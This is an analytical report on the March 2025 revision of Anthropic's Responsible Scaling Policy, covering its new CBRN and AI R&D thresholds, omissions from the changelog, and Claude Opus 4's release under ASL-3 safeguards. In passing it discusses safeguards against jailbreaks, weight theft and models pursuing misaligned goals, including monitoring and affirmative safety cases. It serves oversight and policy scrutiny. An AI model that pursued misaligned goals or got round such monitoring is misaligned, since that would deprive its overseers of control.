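# Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy version 2.1: the March 2025 revision

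## What the policy required before March 2025

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary policy in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, sets out when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic names dangerous abilities before any of its models has them, specifies protections for each, and commits not to proceed without those protections once a model has the ability. Version 1.0 took effect on September 19, 2023, with numbered levels loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials (Anthropic, 2023). The policy covers only catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened otherwise.

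A year later the company rewrote the document. Version 2.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), was in force from October 15, 2024, until March 31, 2025, when version 2.1 replaced it. The new version added one threshold, split another in two and dropped an earlier commitment about future tests.

### The ASL-2 and ASL-3 Standards

Anthropic calls its numbered sets of safeguards AI Safety Level Standards, or ASL Standards. Each consists of a Deployment Standard and a Security Standard. The Deployment Standard deals with misuse by people who have access to the model, including Anthropic's own employees. The Security Standard deals with theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A thief who has the weights can run the model without any of Anthropic's controls. In version 1.0 the company also used the ASL labels for models, as in "an ASL-3 model", but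 since version 2.0 they have described only safeguards.

In October 2024, every Claude model fell under the ASL-2 Standard. For deployment, the standard required Anthropic to publish model cards, enforce a usage policy, train models to refuse harmful requests, detect misuse automatically, and pay bounties for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that bypass a model's refusals for all kinds of harmful requests. For security, it required only that Anthropic be able to stop most opportunistic attackers.

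ASL-3 was much more demanding, though version 2.0 described the results Anthropic wanted and left the specific measures fairly open. To meet the Deployment Standard, the company had to show that its system could withstand persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous ability. This required several layers of defence, quick repair of any breach, and red-teaming (experts attacking the system on purpose) in which realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. To meet the Security Standard, the company had to be "highly protected" against most people who might try to steal the weights. These included hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state-sponsored programs that used broad, untargeted techniques.

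The policy's list of attackers to defend against left out state programs that target Anthropic in particular, for instance with a novel chain of attacks or by compromising an insider. It also left out about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop attacks on flaws nobody else knows about. In version 1.0, Anthropic had at least wanted theft to require "significant expense" from states. It did not repeat that goal in version 2.0, where it described the new list as a clarification. Anthropic justified the exclusions by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would add little to the harm such groups can already do. That testing is the check that a model does not need ASL-4, and in October 2024 Anthropic had not yet written the thresholds for it.

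### Two thresholds and a checkpoint

A Capability Threshold is a preset level of ability at which a model's current safeguards are no longer enough. The Required Safeguards are the measures Anthropic assigns to each threshold. Version 2.0 contained two thresholds.

One threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crossed it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic compared this help with what the same people could do using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year but no specialist knowledge at the start. A model that crossed the threshold required both halves of the ASL-3 Standard.

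The threshold for autonomous AI research and development (AI R&D) joined two conditions with an "or". A model crosses it by being able to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or by causing a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling. The second condition needs some unpacking. Effective compute is a measure of scale that counts both computing power and better algorithms: a model has *K* times the effective compute of another if it performs as well as the other would after training on *K* times the computing power. Anthropic estimated how fast this had grown between 2018 and 2024 by multiplying three yearly rates, 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for improvements made after training (this last an informal guess):

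$$4.2 \times 2.8 \times 3 \approx 35$$

Dramatic acceleration means two years of such growth in a single year, or 35² = 1,225, which the company rounded to 1,000.

Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), who compares AI companies' safety commitments, made some small complaints about that figure in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, his review of the new version. He argued that companies can't observe effective compute directly and have to infer it from noisy benchmark scores. He also argued that a company that waits until it has seen a thousandfold increase over the past year will by then be progressing even faster.

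For a model past the AI R&D threshold, Anthropic required at least the ASL-3 Security Standard. It wrote that it also expected to require security that could hold off states and a strong affirmative case about the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals, but neither was yet a fixed requirement. An affirmative case is a written argument, with evidence, that the company has reduced a risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic's blog post *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) mentioned "potentially ASL-4 or higher standards" for this threshold.

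If Anthropic could show that a model fell short of the Model Autonomy checkpoint, it did not plan to test the model against the full AI R&D threshold, which was harder to reach. The checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In version 1.0, a 50% success rate on roughly similar tasks had been enough to require ASL-3 safeguards. In version 2.0, reaching the checkpoint led only to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer believed that abilities at that level needed ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 also listed sophisticated cyberattacks as a capability to watch, without setting a threshold for them.

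### How Anthropic decided whether a model had crossed a threshold

Testing began with a preliminary assessment, which determined only whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model met this standard if it had a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and other ways of improving its performance. A model that met neither condition did not need full testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, ordered it at their discretion.

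These intervals were looser than the old ones. In version 1.0, Anthropic had promised to test after every fourfold jump in effective compute and also every three months. It had aimed to set its tests so that they went off early, with a sixfold buffer of effective compute before the real danger point, and since six is more than four a model could go on training while the tests ran. In version 2.0 the company dropped the sixfold buffer, on the ground that the science of evaluations was too immature to support a precise figure. It stretched three months to six because the shorter deadline had pushed teams towards frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. (It had also finished one set of evaluations three days late, as Anthropic admitted in its announcement.)

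Stein-Perlman thought six months was acceptable for the time being but noticed a gap in the wording. Anthropic had promised to make the preliminary check "routinely" but had not specified when. If it checked every two months, it could find no full assessment due at five and a half months and not check again until seven and a half. The full assessment would then be late, although Anthropic would not have broken a rule. He did not think Anthropic intended this, but he objected that outsiders could not tell exactly what the company had committed to.

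A notably more capable model went on to a comprehensive assessment, in which Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold, barring surprising advances in techniques that a moderately resourced group could apply to it after training. The company had to map the likely attackers and their routes to harm, then run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It had to assume that attackers might jailbreak or steal the model, so it tested versions without the safety training that could hide an ability. It also had to make an informal forecast of whether further work on the model would change the results before the next round. Ideally, the assessment would take about a month.

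Anthropic put the findings in a Capability Report, where it had to argue that the thresholds were still far enough away. Its chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, from October 2024) made the final decision. If they chose to deploy, they first had to share the decision and the report with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. They did not need either body's approval.

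Stein-Perlman thought this amounted to little more than two people deciding, and he wanted strong third-party audits. An Anthropic employee replied in the comments that no outside body could currently carry them out. Someone from METR, the nonprofit whose framework had inspired the policy, partly disagreed, saying that METR was short of capacity but that the companies' willingness to share access and information was the bigger bottleneck.

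If Anthropic could not show that a model fell short of a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic foresaw that this might happen well before a model was demonstrably dangerous, since its staff might for a long time be unable to either find the relevant ability or rule it out. In that case, the company had to upgrade to the ASL-3 safeguards and, in parallel, confirm through a follow-up assessment that the model did not need ASL-4.

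If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain responses or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If it could not do that, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It also committed not to train any equally or more capable model until it had met the ASL-3 Security Standard.

### What Anthropic promised about later safeguards

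Version 1.0 defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and left the higher levels for later. Anthropic committed to define ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model, meaning before it continued training after a model triggered the ASL-3 evaluations. The list of ASL-3 measures repeated this commitment and specified that Anthropic would write both a definition of ASL-4 capabilities and protocols for "warning sign" evaluations. It would do the same for ASL-5 before training an ASL-4 model, and so on for each higher level. The purpose was to always have rules ready for the next model without defining every level at the outset.

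In section 5 of version 2.0, Anthropic instead promised to add the Capability Thresholds for ASL-4 to the policy, and to assess a model against these "forthcoming" thresholds before deploying any model that had passed a threshold for ASL-3. It now had to describe the dangerous ability in the policy, but could leave the tests for it until the assessment. Section 5 moved the deadline from training to deployment, although under section 4.3 the follow-up assessment was also a condition for training such models. Anthropic dropped its commitment about ASL-5 and beyond.

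The new wording still implied a deadline. Anthropic would have to write the ASL-4 thresholds before it released its first model above an ASL-3 threshold, because it could not assess a model against thresholds that had not been written.

The changelog at the end of version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has eleven entries on what Anthropic called the most notable changes, including the new meaning of "ASL", the demotion of the autonomy threshold to a checkpoint and the longer testing interval. Neither the changelog nor the announcement mentions the promise to define ASL-4 evaluations. In one entry, Anthropic wrote that it would no longer rely on evaluations specified in advance, and a careful reader might have inferred that this promise was gone too. But in the same document the company undertook to record "any differences from the prior draft" in a changelog, and by that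 standard the list is incomplete. In March 2025, Anthropic wrote for the first time, in the changelog of version 2.1, that it had decided not to maintain the commitment.

Readers in October 2024 mostly argued about issues other than the ASL-4 promise. Stein-Perlman covered the testing interval, the chief executive's role and the rules on non-disparagement agreements, but not the promise. Commenters discussed a criticism from someone at SaferAI, an AI safety organization, that the new policy was weaker and vaguer than the old one. Stein-Perlman agreed that it was vaguer and that the AI R&D threshold was much higher than the autonomy threshold it replaced. Near the end of the comments, one reader asked whether Anthropic had removed the requirement to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, but no answer follows.

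In version 2.0, the safeguards for the AI R&D threshold were still largely expectations. Anthropic also promised that once its models reached the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint, it would specify those safeguards more precisely, reconsider its list of thresholds, and begin testing for the full AI R&D threshold. It aimed to have met the ASL-3 Security Standard by then, or to be close to it.

### The warning of February 2025

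Anthropic also applied the procedure to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which was harder to judge than its predecessors. According to the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, which covers the model's testing and safety, the company evaluated six snapshots from different stages of training and gave the decision-makers the highest score that any snapshot reached. One internal team wrote the Capability Report and another criticized it. Because the first results were hard to interpret, the two teams went through several extra rounds before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided that ASL-2 safeguards were still appropriate.

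The model passed, but it had improved in every domain, and people who used it did somewhat better in trials on stand-in tasks for CBRN work. Anthropic ran those trials on an earlier snapshot and did not repeat them on the final model, but it checked that the final model's automated test scores fell in the same range. Based on its recent CBRN testing, Anthropic wrote that there was "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards", but it gave no figure or date. *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, a blog review of the release, took the system card to mean that things looked good for now but that the danger zone was approaching fast.

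Anthropic evidently took its own warning seriously. It later explained in a report on its ASL-3 protections that, after the launch, it decided to put stronger protections in place for its next, most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. If the model did need them, section 5 would require Anthropic to assess it against the ASL-4 thresholds before release, but in February 2025 the policy did not yet contain any such thresholds.

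## What the March 2025 revision changed

Version 2.1 is mostly the same as version 2.0. Anthropic did not change the testing procedure, the ASL-2 and ASL-3 Standards, the interim measures or the rules on who decides. It made nearly all its substantive edits in section 2, which pairs each Capability Threshold with its Required Safeguards, in section 5, which covers the follow-up assessment, and in the appendix of full definitions.

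| Threshold in 2.0 | Threshold in 2.1 | Safeguards in 2.0 | Safeguards in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons: significant help to people with basic technical training | CBRN-3: the same ability | ASL-3 Deployment and Security Standards | The same |
| None | CBRN-4: substantial help to moderately resourced state programs | None | Anthropic expects to require the ASL-4 Deployment and Security Standards, which it had not yet written |
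| AI R&D: doing all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | AI R&D-4: the same ability | At least the ASL-3 Security Standard; Anthropic expects to require security against states and a strong affirmative case about misaligned goals | ASL-3 Security Standard and an affirmative case about misaligned goals, both firm requirements |
| AI R&D: dramatic acceleration in effective scaling (the other half of the same threshold) | AI R&D-5: the same ability | The same as for the entry-level researcher, with stronger security "especially" likely | At least the ASL-4 Security Standard, not yet written; Anthropic expects to require an affirmative case and possibly even stronger security |

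### Help for state weapons programs

The March 2025 revision renamed the existing weapons threshold CBRN-3. It kept the definition, the comparison with the online resources of 2023 and the safeguards from the October 2024 version.

The revision added the CBRN-4 threshold, which a model crosses if it can substantially improve the ability of a moderately resourced state program that already has expert teams to develop CBRN weapons. Anthropic's examples of such help are designing novel weapons, greatly speeding up existing processes and sharply lowering the technical barriers.

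In the appendix, Anthropic added a working definition that differs from the description in section 2. Under this definition, a model crosses CBRN-4 if it enables a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to come close to a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. This covers only biology, although the threshold's name also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that helped a middling state design a better nuclear weapon would meet section 2's description but not the appendix's definition. The team being helped also seems weaker than in section 2, since a state program with "relevant expert teams" presumably has more to draw on than new PhDs.

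The narrower definition does have the advantage of being easier to imagine testing, since a company can recruit recent biology PhDs for a trial but can't easily recruit a state weapons program. But Anthropic did not specify how much time or money the team would have, or what it could use in place of the model, though it had done so for CBRN-3. It also wrote that it "currently" defined the threshold this way, so it evidently thought the definition might change.

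The safeguards for CBRN-4 are even less definite. Anthropic wrote that it expected the threshold to require both halves of the ASL-4 Standard and planned to explain in a future update what those involved. In March 2025 it had therefore described the dangerous ability but not the protections that would make it safe to have a model with that ability. This was enough to release a model under ASL-3, which required Anthropic to show that the model was well short of the abilities that needed stronger protections. It could test for those abilities without having built the protections.

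### One AI research threshold becomes two

The old AI research threshold applied the same safeguards to two very different conditions. A model could do a junior researcher's job without doubling the pace of the whole field. Anthropic made each condition a separate threshold, which let it attach stronger safeguards to the more extreme one.

The revision tightened the security rule for AI R&D-5, the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic now required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard instead of ASL-3, and briefly described the ASL-4 standard as protection against theft of the weights by state-level adversaries.

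Version 2.1 relaxed the security expectation for AI R&D-4, the threshold for a model that can replace an entry-level researcher. In version 2.0, Anthropic expected to require protection against states for any model past the AI R&D threshold, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". Version 2.1 dropped that expectation for models that reach only AI R&D-4. Stein-Perlman, who had reviewed the October version, wrote in a short online note that he was "slightly sad" that security beyond ASL-3 had gone from being especially likely in the case of dramatic acceleration to applying only in that case.

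Since the old wording was an expectation, Anthropic didn't break a promise by removing it, but the effect could be large. Anthropic leaves targeted attacks by states out of ASL-3 security on the grounds that the model would add little to what states can already do. That is reasonable for a model that helps science graduates make weapons that a state can already make. It is a much weaker reason for a model that can do the work of Anthropic's junior staff, because a state that stole the weights could run many copies to speed up its own AI program.

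The affirmative case for AI R&D-4 changed in both directions at once. Anthropic turned its expectation into a commitment and set out what the document must contain. It must identify the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels. It must cover, as relevant:

- evidence about what the model can do;
- evidence about its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend;
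- monitoring and other measures against the risk;
- the overall reasoning that connects these.

In the process, Anthropic removed the word "strong" and a parenthetical promise that the case would be "made with accountability for both the reasoning and implementation". It had never explained what that accountability would involve, but the natural reading is that someone would have to answer for whether the argument was sound and whether the company had done what it described. Stein-Perlman regretted the loss of this phrase and of Anthropic's commitment to specify the case more precisely later. His second complaint is only partly fair, because the list of contents is a more precise specification, and Anthropic supplied it before the checkpoint at which it had promised to. But the list only covers topics, and Anthropic did not say how strong the evidence must be or who outside the company, if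 anyone, must find it convincing.

Anthropic also made a smaller cut in the appendix. In version 2.0, it wrote that it would judge whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher "by performance on representative tasks". Version 2.1 keeps the ability but omits how Anthropic would judge it. The effect depends on what replaces the tasks. Self-contained tasks are usually easier than a job, where nobody has divided up the work beforehand, so a model might pass the tasks and still be a poor employee. Such a model would arguably have crossed the threshold under the old wording, but Anthropic could now hold that it had not, and outsiders would have no stated test for checking that conclusion.

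Anthropic committed to making an affirmative case for AI R&D-4, but for AI R&D-5 it wrote only that it expected to require one, "as with AI R&D-4". The slip probably matters little in practice, since a model that can dramatically speed up AI progress can almost certainly do a junior researcher's work and would need the case for that reason. As in version 2.0, neither AI research threshold requires a stronger Deployment Standard, so crossing AI R&D-4 would not by itself oblige Anthropic to add any protection against misuse by its customers or its own staff.

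### The arithmetic of AI R&D-5

Anthropic kept version 2.0's definition of dramatic acceleration, including its estimate that effective compute grows 35-fold a year and its threshold of 1,000-fold growth a year, which is 35² (1,225) rounded down. Effective compute doubles about every ten weeks at the estimated rate and about every five weeks at the threshold. The rounding makes the threshold only slightly easier to reach, because a thousandfold increase equals about 1.94 years of ordinary progress instead of two.

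The guess for improvements after training, a factor of 3, has a much greater effect, because squaring the total also squares any error in it. If the true factor were 2, the yearly rate would be about 24 and the threshold about 550. If it were 4, the yearly rate would be about 47 and the threshold about 2,200. The threshold could therefore differ by a factor of four, even though its definition in words, two years of average progress in one, would stay the same.

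Anthropic would count the threshold as reached if it "observed or projected" such an increase in the effective training compute of the world's most capable model. Including projected increases lets the company act on a forecast instead of waiting for a year of such rapid progress to finish. But the definition measures the pace of the whole field, whereas the threshold is supposed to concern what one model can cause. In principle, companies could produce the increase just by buying more chips. If algorithms and later improvements advanced at their usual rates, though, computing power would have to grow almost 150-fold in a year, compared with the usual 4.2-fold, to produce a 1,225-fold increase in effective compute. A jump of that size would be hard to explain without a big change in how AI research is done, so the measure is a plausible sign of automated research even though it does not identify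 the cause.

### When Anthropic must describe the safeguards

Anthropic added a commitment in section 2 to describe the Required Safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before it trains or deploys a model that reaches that threshold. This applies to CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, the two thresholds that depend on an ASL-4 Standard that did not exist. Nothing else in version 2.1 sets a deadline for writing that standard.

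The deadline is hard to apply to training, because a company normally learns what a model can do by testing it during or after training. To meet the deadline reliably, Anthropic would have to forecast that its next model might reach CBRN-4 and write the safeguards before training starts. The company monitors abilities during training and makes informal forecasts, so this is possible, but it depends on the forecast being right.

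At the same time, Anthropic removed two of the promises tied to the Model Autonomy checkpoint: to specify the safeguards for AI research in more detail and to update its list of thresholds. It kept the others, including a public update on its progress and the start of testing for "the full Autonomous AI R&D Capability Threshold". (It had just created two full thresholds and left the word in the singular, so this sentence does not specify which one it would test for.)

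The old deadline for stating requirements covered only AI research, but it came early, when models were still well below the dangerous level of ability. The new rule covers every threshold but allows Anthropic to wait until just before a model reaches that level. Losing the early deadline is a modest loss for AI R&D-4, because Anthropic had by then stated its requirements, but a larger one for AI R&D-5, where most of the detail was still missing.

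### The rewritten follow-up assessment

Section 5 covers models that need stronger safeguards than they currently have. Anthropic has to upgrade the safeguards and check that the upgrade is enough, because the next set might also be too weak for the model. In version 2.0, the section covered only the move from ASL-2 to ASL-3, and it referred to ASL-4 thresholds that Anthropic was still working on.

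In version 2.1, Anthropic replaced this with a general rule. Whenever it upgrades a model to the Required Safeguards, it will do two things in parallel:

1. update the policy to include any additional Capability Thresholds for which those safeguards would be insufficient;
2. assess the model again to establish that it is far enough below those thresholds.

If a model might have crossed CBRN-3, Anthropic starts putting the ASL-3 safeguards in place. Meanwhile, it identifies which abilities would be too dangerous even under ASL-3, adds any that are missing from the policy, and tests the model against them. CBRN-4, which was already in the policy, is an obvious example. If a later model crossed CBRN-4, Anthropic would repeat these steps with the ASL-4 safeguards. The old section had no rule for that later round.

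The new section no longer contains Anthropic's promise to do the assessment before deployment, but section 4.3 still makes the assessment a condition for deployment, and section 6.1 sets a similar condition. Anthropic did give up its separate promise to publish ASL-4 thresholds, which it had by then largely kept by writing CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5.

The general rule also replaced version 1.0's promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance. Under the new section 5, Anthropic can write the thresholds while it is already upgrading a model's safeguards, and design the tests afterward. A threshold describes what the company fears, but a test with a stated passing score also commits the company, before it sees the results, to what it will count as evidence.

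### What Anthropic told readers about the changes

The changelog for version 2.1 has two entries. Under "New Capability Thresholds", Anthropic listed CBRN-4, the split in the AI research threshold and "additional detail" on the safeguards. Under "Iterative Commitment", it announced the general rule and said it was dropping its commitment to define evaluations for the next level, which it said would add unnecessary complexity because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

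Anthropic's argument has some merit. A model can be close to a weapons threshold while far from automating research, so a promise that depended on the phrase "an ASL-3 model" needed rewriting. But that is a reason to drop the levels from the promise, and it does not explain why Anthropic had to drop the tests too. The company could have promised, for instance, to publish tests for each threshold before a model came near it.

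The entry's last sentence, which commits Anthropic to reconsidering "the whole list" of thresholds at every upgrade, understandably confused Stein-Perlman, because section 5 does not contain that commitment. In section 5, Anthropic promises to add thresholds for which the new safeguards would be insufficient, whereas reconsidering the whole list could also mean raising or removing existing ones.

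Several of the other edits are missing from the changelog altogether. Anthropic did not list:

- the end of the expectation of stronger security for AI R&D-4;
- the removal of "accountability" and "representative tasks";
- the two promises it had dropped from the checkpoint;
- the new deadline for describing safeguards.

The last of these would have reflected well on the company, so the omissions look more like loose record-keeping than an attempt to hide every weakening. They still fall short of Anthropic's promise to record any differences.

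On its website's updates page, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and summarized the new CBRN threshold, the split and the general commitment to reevaluate thresholds. It did not mention there that it had ended a commitment, though it admitted this on the last page of the policy document. Somebody who read only the summary would have thought that Anthropic had added an obligation without dropping any.

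A marked-up comparison would have made all of this visible at once. The updates page, where the newest entry is from August 2026, links such comparisons for version 2.2 and for versions 3.1 to 3.4. It has none for version 2.1. It has none for versions 2.0 and 3.0 either, but those were rewrites, for which a comparison would have been mostly crossed-out text. Version 2.1 is the only partial revision without one. (There are also two copies of version 2.1 online. In the other copy Anthropic uploaded, the page numbers in the table of contents are out of date and there is a stray link, but the policy wording is the same.)

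### The numbering problem and the first reactions

The names of the new thresholds caused some confusion because their numbers do not always match the ASL they require. CBRN-3 requires ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4, but AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security and AI R&D-5 requires at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic did not explain the numbers in the document.

Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not know what the "4" in AI R&D-4 meant and that it might be a mistake. He noted that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had announced on Twitter that the updates clarified "our ASL-4/5 thresholds for AI R&D". This contradicted the policy, under which the thresholds require ASL-3 and ASL-4 security. Version 2.1 does not mention ASL-5. Stein-Perlman thought Clark had misspoken, but said it was possible that Clark was right and the policy was wrong. If Anthropic had meant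 AI R&D-4 to require ASL-4 security, the names would make sense, and the company would have to protect an automated junior researcher against theft by states.

The evidence favours the table in the policy. When Anthropic issued version 2.2 six weeks later, it amended a footnote about insiders and left the thresholds unchanged. But the confusion persisted, including inside the company. In an online discussion after the release of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic employee gave AI R&D-4 as an example of an ASL-4 threshold, and other participants pointed out that it required only ASL-3 security. One of them plausibly suggested that Anthropic may have moved the old AI research threshold up a number because it was much further off than the old weapons threshold, while leaving its security requirement at ASL-3.

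Outsiders otherwise paid little attention to the revision in April 2025. Stein-Perlman introduced it as a minor update, and his objections took up only a few lines. One reader who replied to him worried that a company could easily escape its rules through a series of small changes. No one outside Anthropic seems to have published a detailed review that month, favourable or critical. The end of the promise became a wider controversy only later, when Obsolete published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

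## Claude Opus 4 and the dispute over the dropped commitment

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 (Perrigo 2025, *TIME*), seven weeks after version 2.1 took effect. It was the first model the company had to test against the new thresholds. By then version 2.2 was in force, which kept the same thresholds but excluded more insiders from the scope of the ASL-3 Security Standard.

### ASL-3 as a precaution

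Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside it. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 under the ASL-2 Standard and put Opus 4 under ASL-3, which it had never used for a release before. It had been unable to rule out that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3, the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons, but had not determined that the model had crossed it.

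One reason was a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the control group an average of 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. The Opus 4 group's score was about 2.5 times the control group's. Anthropic had estimated that an increase of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that an increase of 5 times would add significantly to it.

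Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out CBRN-3. That was sensible with groups this small. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the factor would have been almost 2.9. However, every participant made critical errors, including those who had Opus 4.

Anthropic also tested whether the models could work through the steps of acquiring a virus on their own. It treated a score below 50% as ruling out the dangerous ability and a score above 80% as confirming it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task, above the upper threshold, and 72% on the other.

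Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company's policy lets it release a model under a higher standard than it is sure the model needs. This makes the decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 sound more voluntary than it was, because Anthropic had to apply them once it could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold. The company deserves credit for starting work on the safeguards before it knew it would need them. It also kept the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model was below CBRN-3.

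The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' messages and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also concerns chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls. For example, an employee who wants access to the model's weights needs a second person's approval each time, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

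### How Anthropic ruled out CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4

To release Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic also had to show that the model did not need stronger protections. It relied mostly on tests that could rule out dangerous abilities. If a model fails at tasks that anyone with a dangerous ability could do, it presumably lacks that ability. Passing is much weaker evidence that the model has the ability, because the tasks cover only a small part of the real work.

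| Level tested | Test | Pass mark | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-4 | Creative biology: unusual questions about engineering harmless organisms | None; a score similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's counts as weak evidence that the ability is absent | 0.45 on average, against 0.41 for 3.7 Sonnet |
| CBRN-4 | Six computational tasks on analysing and engineering pathogens | A lower and an upper bound for each task, chosen with outside partners | Clearly under the bar on four tasks; a substantial share of answers above the lower bound on the other two |
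| CBRN-4 | Two days of questioning by one expert in bioengineering and biosecurity | None; the expert wrote a report | Some help in at least one place, but about as capable as 3.7 Sonnet |
| Model Autonomy checkpoint | 42 real software problems that should take a person over an hour | More than 50% solved, averaged over ten runs | 16.6 of 42, or 40% |
| Model Autonomy checkpoint | Removing near-duplicate lines from a file | An accuracy (F1) score of at least 80% in 20% of attempts | 15 of 46 attempts, or 33% |
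| AI R&D-4 | Speeding up low-level code used in training AI models | A 4-fold to 100-fold speedup, depending on the variant | About 73-fold in the best run; below the mark on the hard variant |
| AI R&D-4 | Training a controller for four-legged walking | A score of 1 | 1.25 in the best run |

The evidence on CBRN-4 is weaker than Anthropic implied when it concluded that Opus 4 was "still far from the ASL-4 threshold". Two of the three tests had no pass mark. For both, Anthropic argued mainly that Opus 4 was not much better than 3.7 Sonnet, which it had already judged to be far below the threshold. That argument holds only if the earlier judgement was right, and it becomes less reliable each time a company repeats it, because many small improvements can add up. Anthropic acknowledged this problem when discussing the creative biology questions and did not treat them as strong evidence.

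The creative biology scores are hard to interpret for other reasons. SecureBio, the organization that wrote the questions, expected human experts to score only about 10%, but nobody had yet measured how they did. When Anthropic took Opus 4's best answer out of 30 attempts at each question, the score rose to 0.81. Anthropic preferred the average score because an attacker would not know which of the 30 answers was right. This reasoning is reasonable for a novice, but less so for a state program, which could check promising answers in a laboratory.

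The computational tasks did have numerical bounds, and on two of the six a substantial share of answers exceeded the lower bound. Anthropic partly discounted high scores because it found that models could sometimes look up or remember an answer instead of working it out. None of the three tests measured how far a model lifts a team of new PhD biologists towards a world-class bioweapons program, which is the measure described in the policy's appendix. The trial with human participants was for CBRN-3. All three tests concerned biology. For chemical weapons, Anthropic relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which gave it only high-level results.

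The case on AI R&D-4 was stronger. Under the policy, Anthropic could have ruled out both AI research thresholds by showing that Opus 4 fell short of the Model Autonomy checkpoint, but the two checkpoint tests gave different results. Anthropic therefore also relied on harder tests. Opus 4 made large gains on some of them but scored lower than 3.7 Sonnet on a newer set of self-contained research tasks. Anthropic also surveyed some of its researchers, who agreed that the model could not do the work of an entry-level colleague by itself. The survey was the only test that addressed the threshold directly, but its weakness is that all the respondents worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model.

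### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Within a day of the release, Garrison Lovely, the freelance journalist who writes Obsolete, argued that Anthropic had released a model it classed as risky without meeting one of its own requirements. In 2023, the company had promised to define ASL-4 evaluations before it trained an ASL-3 model. Lovely wrote that its latest policy "doesn't publicly define ASL-4".

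After publication, Anthropic pointed out to him that the policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. He added this to the article and refined his argument, writing that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign" evaluations, which the policy lacked. He kept the original sentence. It is true of the ASL-4 Standard, since Anthropic had not yet written the safeguards, but a reader could easily take it to mean that Anthropic had not described the dangerous abilities either.

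At least one reader cited the article in an online forum and accused Anthropic of reaching ASL-3 without having defined ASL-4. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, replied that this was false. He wrote that CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 were clearly specified and that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 for both before release. His team's job includes criticizing the company's Capability Reports, though he posts in a personal capacity. The reader apologized and withdrew the accusation.

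Lovely then joined the discussion and quoted the 2023 wording, which promised evaluations. Hubinger's reply only partly answers this. Anthropic had tests for the higher thresholds by the time it released Opus 4, but it published them in the system card together with the results, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose the pass marks before it saw the scores. This is less than Anthropic promised in 2023, particularly for CBRN-4, where most of the tests had no pass mark.

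An Anthropic spokesperson had given Obsolete a different defence before publication, saying that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. This is correct, so Anthropic did not violate the policy in force when it released Opus 4. But the company changed the rule shortly before it would have mattered. Anthropic trained Opus 4 partly on internet data up to March 2025, so the model was probably still in training around the time Anthropic wrote that it was not keeping the promise.

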